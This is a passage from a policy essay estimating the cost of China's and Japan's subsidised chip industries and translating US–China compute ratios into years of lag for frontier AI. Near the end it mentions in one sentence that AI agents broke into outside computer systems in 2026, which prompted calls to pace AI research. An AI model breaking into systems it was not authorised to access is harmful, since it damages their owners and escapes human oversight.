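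Users also get less performance from the chips than their specifications state. If all Huawei's chips fell as far short of their rated speed as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, the extra cost at September prices would grow by only $2 billion. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips probably cost more than this adjustment would capture, because a lab that releases a model months late may lose customers to a rival, a loss no one has estimated.

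### Factories and memory before money

A lack of money does not appear to be holding Huawei back, since that would leave it with unsold chips or falling prices. It is nearly doubling its output in 2026, yet its prices have risen by a fifth or more because buyers are competing for the available chips. TrendForce reports that a smaller Chinese chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, gave the TikTok developer ByteDance processors that it had meant to use itself. It also reports a plan by DeepSeek to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at one data centre, which is half of all the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

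More money would mostly push prices higher in the short run, because Chinese memory makers can supply enough HBM for only around 240,000 950DTs. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 45 million. Epoch AI cites analysts who expect CXMT to triple its memory capacity by 2030 and to raise HBM's share of it from 9% to more than 30%. That would increase its HBM capacity tenfold, still far short of the nearly two-hundredfold increase needed. Meanwhile SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which supply Nvidia, will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants.

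Making the processors would take about 1.8 million wafers a year at today's likely yields, roughly a third of the silicon SMIC now sells. If a $20 billion factory could process 30,000 wafers a month, SMIC would need five more, for $100 billion. China could pay for them with half a percent of one year's GDP. But without EUV machines, each factory would process fewer than 30,000 wafers a month.

Money would become a constraint if the factories succeeded in making chips in large numbers. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. At prices from earlier in 2026, 15 million would cost China $190 billion a year more than the Nvidia equivalent, which is close to 1% of GDP. Huawei's costs should have fallen by then, but so should Nvidia's prices.

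### Japan's bet on Rapidus

Japan is trying something similar with an economy about a fifth the size of China's. Rapidus, a Tokyo company that Japanese firms set up in 2022 with government backing, aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. It does not sell chips in volume yet, so all the support it receives is fixed rather than tied to sales.

Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* puts cumulative aid since fiscal 2022 at up to 2.45 trillion yen, including the 631.5 billion yen that the industry ministry announced in April 2026. The ministry is considering another 300 billion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026). It has also invested 250 billion yen in Rapidus shares. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026) reports that in October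 the ministry disclosed plans to invest 400 billion yen more by fiscal 2029. Including the funding still planned or under consideration, the total is about 3.4 trillion yen, or roughly $22 billion.

The IMF expects Japan's GDP to be $4.34 trillion in 2026 (张, 2026, *IMF：日本GDP明年或降至全球第六*), or about 680 trillion yen at the late-2025 rate of 157 yen to the dollar. The April grant and this year's share purchase together cost 0.11% of GDP. From fiscal 2022 to 2029, the cost averages about 0.06% of GDP a year. Japan is therefore spending about the same share of its GDP on one company as China spends on the extra cost of Huawei's AI chips.

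These figures exclude the state's loan guarantees. Japan's three largest banks plan to lend Rapidus about 2 trillion yen, and the ministry will guarantee around 80% of it. If Rapidus failed after borrowing the full amount, the state could lose another 1.6 trillion yen, bringing its total cost to about 5 trillion yen, or 0.7% of one year's GDP.

The plan for Rapidus has grown before its factory has sold anything. TrendForce (2025) put total government support at 2.9 trillion yen in November 2025, and current plans add up to about half a trillion more. By that November, Rapidus had also raised its estimate of the total investment it needs from roughly 5 trillion yen to 7 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Private firms have been much more cautious, supplying perhaps 170 billion of the 268 billion yen reported in Jiji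 Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*, or about a twentieth of what the state has given or planned.

Once production starts, the rest of the formula applies. If Rapidus made 300,000 wafers a year and each cost $10,000 more than customers would pay, the loss would be $3 billion a year, or 0.07% of GDP. The wafer count and the cost gap are invented, but with losses of that size Japan could probably keep one trailing factory open for decades. It could not build an industry on Nvidia's scale at Huawei's costs, because the extra cost of $490 billion a year would be 11% of its GDP.

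Rapidus can buy EUV machines, which gives it a better chance of catching up than SMIC has. But its potential customers are free to buy from TSMC, so the state can't quietly pass the cost on to them. The government holds a golden share, which lets it veto key decisions, and it gains more votes if the company's management worsens, but neither power commits it to stop paying. Rapidus hopes to list on the stock market around fiscal 2031. Until then, the Diet, Japan's parliament, has to approve the money in each year's budget.

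## What this implies for forecasts of several AI powers

China can probably afford a trailing AI chip industry for decades. Whether it will also be one of several powers with frontier AI, meaning AI at or near the best level anywhere, depends on when it gets the computing power. A country that gets the same capacity years after its rival may be unable to catch up in AI.

### What forecasters expect of Chinese hardware

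The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and partly makes up for its disadvantage by stealing an American model. In *Why America Wins*, the group explains why it expects China to stay behind. It places the crucial period in 2027–2028, when SMIC will still be catching up, its chips will still be expensive, and China will probably still need some smuggled ones.

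A member of the team defended this view in a reply under the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*. They estimated that American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones and that American hardware is about twice as cost-efficient as Huawei's CloudMatrix, which makes a combined gap of eight to ten times. But the same person gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, if it masters EUV and American data centres run short of power. On this view, the number of AI powers depends largely on whether the decisive years come before or after 2030.

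McGuire's forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic about China. McGuire expects Chinese output to grow roughly linearly while demand for computing grows exponentially, so the shortage gets worse every year.

Barath Harithas argued in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the Americans. He estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That would let China match the largest American training clusters of the time, about 100,000 chips, and possibly keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. By 2030 a single model might need millions of chips, and a collection of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips would no longer be enough. The count also overstates China's computing power, because 1.9 million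 of its 4.6 million chips were H20s and similar models. An H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as the H200 it derives from.

Lennart Heim predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but argued that this would matter less than people feared. A country with limited computing power can still train a leading model, but it can't run as many copies or try out as many designs. Heim estimated that America had roughly ten times China's total computing power, enough to run ten times as many AI "employees". The best Chinese models came close to the American ones but didn't match them, so Heim was somewhat too optimistic about them, but his distinction between building a model and running it at scale has held up well.

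A May 2026 paper by Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, describes two possible outcomes for 2028. In one, Washington has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs, and democracies hold a commanding lead. In the other, Washington has not done so, and China competes near the frontier.

Writers who expect China to close the gap often point to electricity. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) describes China building vast amounts of power capacity while many American data centres wait for grid connections. The best evidence on the value of this advantage is Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's *The Compute Coalition* (2026), which compares data centre finances across countries. In their model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, more than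 a doubling of its electricity price would. Cheap power therefore helps China little, and quick connections help only if it has chips to install. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) reports that the United States should keep a substantial lead in data-centre capacity through 2030.

Others expect China to get more out of each chip. Harithas thinks Chinese labs will look for AI methods that need far less computing. They have good reason to, but better methods spread, and a rival with nine times as many chips would benefit from them too.

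### Estimates of compute shares

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the American share of global computing power would rise from about 60% in 2025 to 80% by 2028 (IANS, *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put the current shares at 46% for the United States and 21% for China, and expected China's share to reach 30% by 2030 (Li, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, 2026).

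Wu's figures probably cover computers of every kind. Researchers who count AI chips find a wider gap. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026).

American export policy could change these ratios faster than Huawei can. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below four. In the institute's most permissive scenario, where other American firms could also sell comparable chips, China would gain slightly more than the United States.

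McGuire also calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. They would do more than three times as much arithmetic as everything Huawei makes this year. Split evenly among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would let each company build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest in the world when McGuire wrote. Washington has agreed to the sales, but deliveries also need Beijing's consent.

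### Turning a ratio into years

A ratio of nine or 25 to one is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the leader is growing. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and quadruples it every year. It had 25 units a year ago, about 6 two years ago and 1.6 three years ago. A follower with 4 units, a 25th of the leader's total, therefore has what the leader had between two and three years ago. The general formula is:

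years behind = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of the leader's compute)

For a gap of 25 and growth of 4 times a year, it gives 3.22 ÷ 1.39, or 2.3 years.

The growth factor should measure the same quantity as the gap. The computing power used to train a frontier model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Sales of new capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

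| Compute gap | Lag in years if the leader grows 4 times a year | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 9 (AI computing power, United States and China) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 25 (output in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 (output in 2028, Nvidia and Huawei with Chinese memory only) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

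The gap of 25 is in yearly output, so the 2.5 column fits it best and puts Huawei about three and a half years behind. The gap of nine is in installed capacity, for which 3.3 is the better factor, and this puts the lag at just under two years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, similarly equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

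If both sides grow 3.3-fold a year, the ratio stays at nine and the lag stays at 1.8 years. If China grows only 2.5-fold a year, the ratio reaches 21 after three years and the lag grows to 2.5 years.

Even on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei would produce less computing power in 2030 than Nvidia is producing in 2026. That puts Huawei more than four years behind, and we can see this without using the formula.

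### Why Chinese models trail by only months

Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than the formula suggests. Epoch AI calculated that they had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited that figure to a House committee in April 2026. Dan Wang puts the lag at six to nine months. Under the formula, a seven-month lag would imply a compute gap of about two to one.

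Much of the difference comes from foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up China's supply from each source, mostly up to the end of 2025:

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chip designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
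| Renting in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what China's models would need for training and daily use, reached nearly the same total. The smuggling figure is sensitive to individual reports, and its 2025 component rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single news story about executives accused of plotting to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Even the Chinese designers' total depends heavily on foreign manufacturing, because TSMC made roughly 3 million of Huawei's dies.

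The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, so everyone else had about six times as much computing power as China. If China had relied only on its own designers' chips, the ratio would have been 19 to one. With computing power growing 3.3 times a year, foreign chips cut China's lag from about 2.5 years to 1.5.

Renting is now the largest source and is growing fast. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that China's remote access to foreign chips would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase is larger than the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese memory in any year before 2029. American rules allow Chinese companies to rent chips that they may not own. ChinaTalk doubts that labs can train large models on rented chips, because sending data over such long distances causes delays. This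 objection seems weak, since a lab can run a whole training job inside one foreign data centre. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Chinese labs also only need to match their direct rivals. American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train their best models, as Heim points out, and several of them compete with one another. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which would put the Chinese lab about a year behind.

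Published research and copying could explain the remaining five months. According to Alexander, most advances by one country quickly reach the other. Chinese labs also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a dispute in Washington over distillation, which the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 revived in the summer of 2026.

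America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation is the main explanation, because the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025. Chinese developers would lag steadily if each release copied the last American one, but a constant compute ratio or a constant delay in the spread of ideas would have the same effect. The steady lag therefore doesn't show which cause matters most.

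The seven-month lag is weak evidence about Huawei's chips because, according to Epoch AI, more than 90% of a sample of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The lag is also measured only between released models. If American labs withhold their strongest systems, the true gap is wider, and Chinese labs cannot distil those systems.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

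Harithas's idea that China could concentrate its chips at one site can now be checked. Huawei owns one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then estimated which Huawei chips would have been available to fill the buildings.

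The estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI studied are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

At growth of 3.3 to 4 times a year, a 14-to-one gap means a lag of about two years. A historical comparison gives the same lag, since Elon Musk's company xAI had about 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis in 2024, slightly more than Horinger has now.

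China could concentrate its chips more than it does. Horinger had used only about 11% of Huawei's 910Cs by August. All 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 would amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or three-fifths of Colossus 2. Putting them in one place would require the network and software to keep nine times as many chips working together as at Horinger, and would leave none for other Chinese users. Harithas was right that concentration can bring China into the same range, but China had not visibly tried it on that scale by late 2026.

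Electricity doesn't limit Horinger, because China could supply the roughly 2.4 gigawatts its computers would need, at their present efficiency, to match Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building for the newer Ascend 950s should open. Its capital cost would rise from $6.4 billion to $13.3 billion, or from $79,000 to $94,000 per H100-equivalent. The 950DT does less arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C, so computing power gets more expensive as Huawei comes to rely on Chinese factories.

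### When a follower still counts as a pole

Forecasters call a world with several independent centres of power multipolar, and each centre a pole. China doesn't need the best AI to be a pole, because for some purposes a model only has to be good enough. Software that recognises tanks in drone footage, or a chatbot that helps a hospital with its paperwork, works just as well when an American model is better.

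Military uses that pit one side's AI against the other's are different. Parrack argues that nine times as much computing power would let the United States field several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. That advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer network that defenders have to protect in full. Still, the side with more copies of a model can search its own systems for weaknesses first.

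China can provide AI services at home, but demand may outgrow supply. Li also reported that the China Telecom Research Institute expects Chinese use of AI to grow from 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026 to more than 35 quintillion in 2030, or about 4.3-fold a year. For this work, memory bandwidth is the fairest measure of what Huawei can offer. Epoch AI expects the total bandwidth of Huawei's chips with Chinese memory to grow about threefold a year to 2028, rising from 1.4% of Nvidia's total to 3.2%. For supply to keep up with demand, models would have to use roughly a third less bandwidth per token each year. They have been improving faster than that, but newer models also use more tokens for each task.

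Open models give China influence abroad that its chips can't. Chinese labs let anyone download many of their best models, so a company in Brazil or Indonesia can run them on Nvidia chips. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, finds that permissive licences and low prices are speeding up the spread of Chinese AI, although the top American models remain slightly ahead. Chips are harder to export. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips worldwide, and the first foreign cluster of Ascend 950DTs is a single project.

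China also has leverage in negotiations. Harithas compares AI with nuclear deterrence, where a state can deter a rival that has more warheads. A country whose models trail by months can wreck an AI agreement by staying out of it, so other governments have to offer it something to join. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that chips and cloud computing could "lock in" an American lead. People who hold that belief have little reason to bargain.

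The case for China as one of several AI powers is weakest if AI starts to do most AI research. Labs would then turn computing power into researchers, and the leader could pull away. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes a lab about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to a square-root relationship. If an American lab had that advantage, a Chinese lab working alone would cover 6.3 months of the American lab's progress in a year, and a seven-month lag would grow to nearly 13 months after one year and 18 after two.

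Copying could keep the lag from growing, but only while there are American models to copy. Chinese labs could distil the models that American companies sell, and spies could steal others. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while labs remain so poorly protected. A stolen model would let a Chinese lab catch up immediately, but the lab would then start to fall behind again because it would have fewer chips on which to run copies of the model as researchers.

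### If the leading labs agree to slow down

After AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026, the heads of several leading companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for "pacing" the frontier. Parrack uses the word to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power labs use for it, while the labs keep selling AI.

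If American labs stopped improving their models, a Chinese lab that has 3.5 times less computing power, but multiplies it by 2.5 each year, would match their current computing power in about 1.4 years. It could match their models' performance sooner by copying, perhaps in the seven months by which Chinese models trail today. A long unilateral halt would therefore probably create a second frontier power.

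A cap needn't go that far. If each American lab used as much computing power for research as its Chinese rival, the two would progress at about the same speed and the lag would stay the same. An American lab with twice as much would progress about 1.4 times as fast and still pull ahead. Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down, because its main advantage is the number of chips it has for running AI. If China put half its computing power into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else as China. Several American labs compete at the frontier, though, and if four of them each matched China's research computing power, the ratio would be 14.

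This argument assumes that China won't pool its chips in one national project while American companies stay separate, and that the American advantage will last. If the largest American lab held a fifth of US computing power, it would have less than twice as much as a fully pooled China. The Institute for Progress's figures show that chip sales could quickly shrink the American advantage.

An agreement that included China could put both sides under the same limit. A Chinese lab that reached the limit would no longer lag in training, but the American advantage in running AI would remain. Each side would want proof that the other was complying. Satellites can find a site like Horinger by its cooling towers, although Harithas expects China to hide some clusters among aluminium smelters and other heavy users of power. Rented chips are harder to trace because American officials don't know which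 customers are using the data centres in Southeast Asia.
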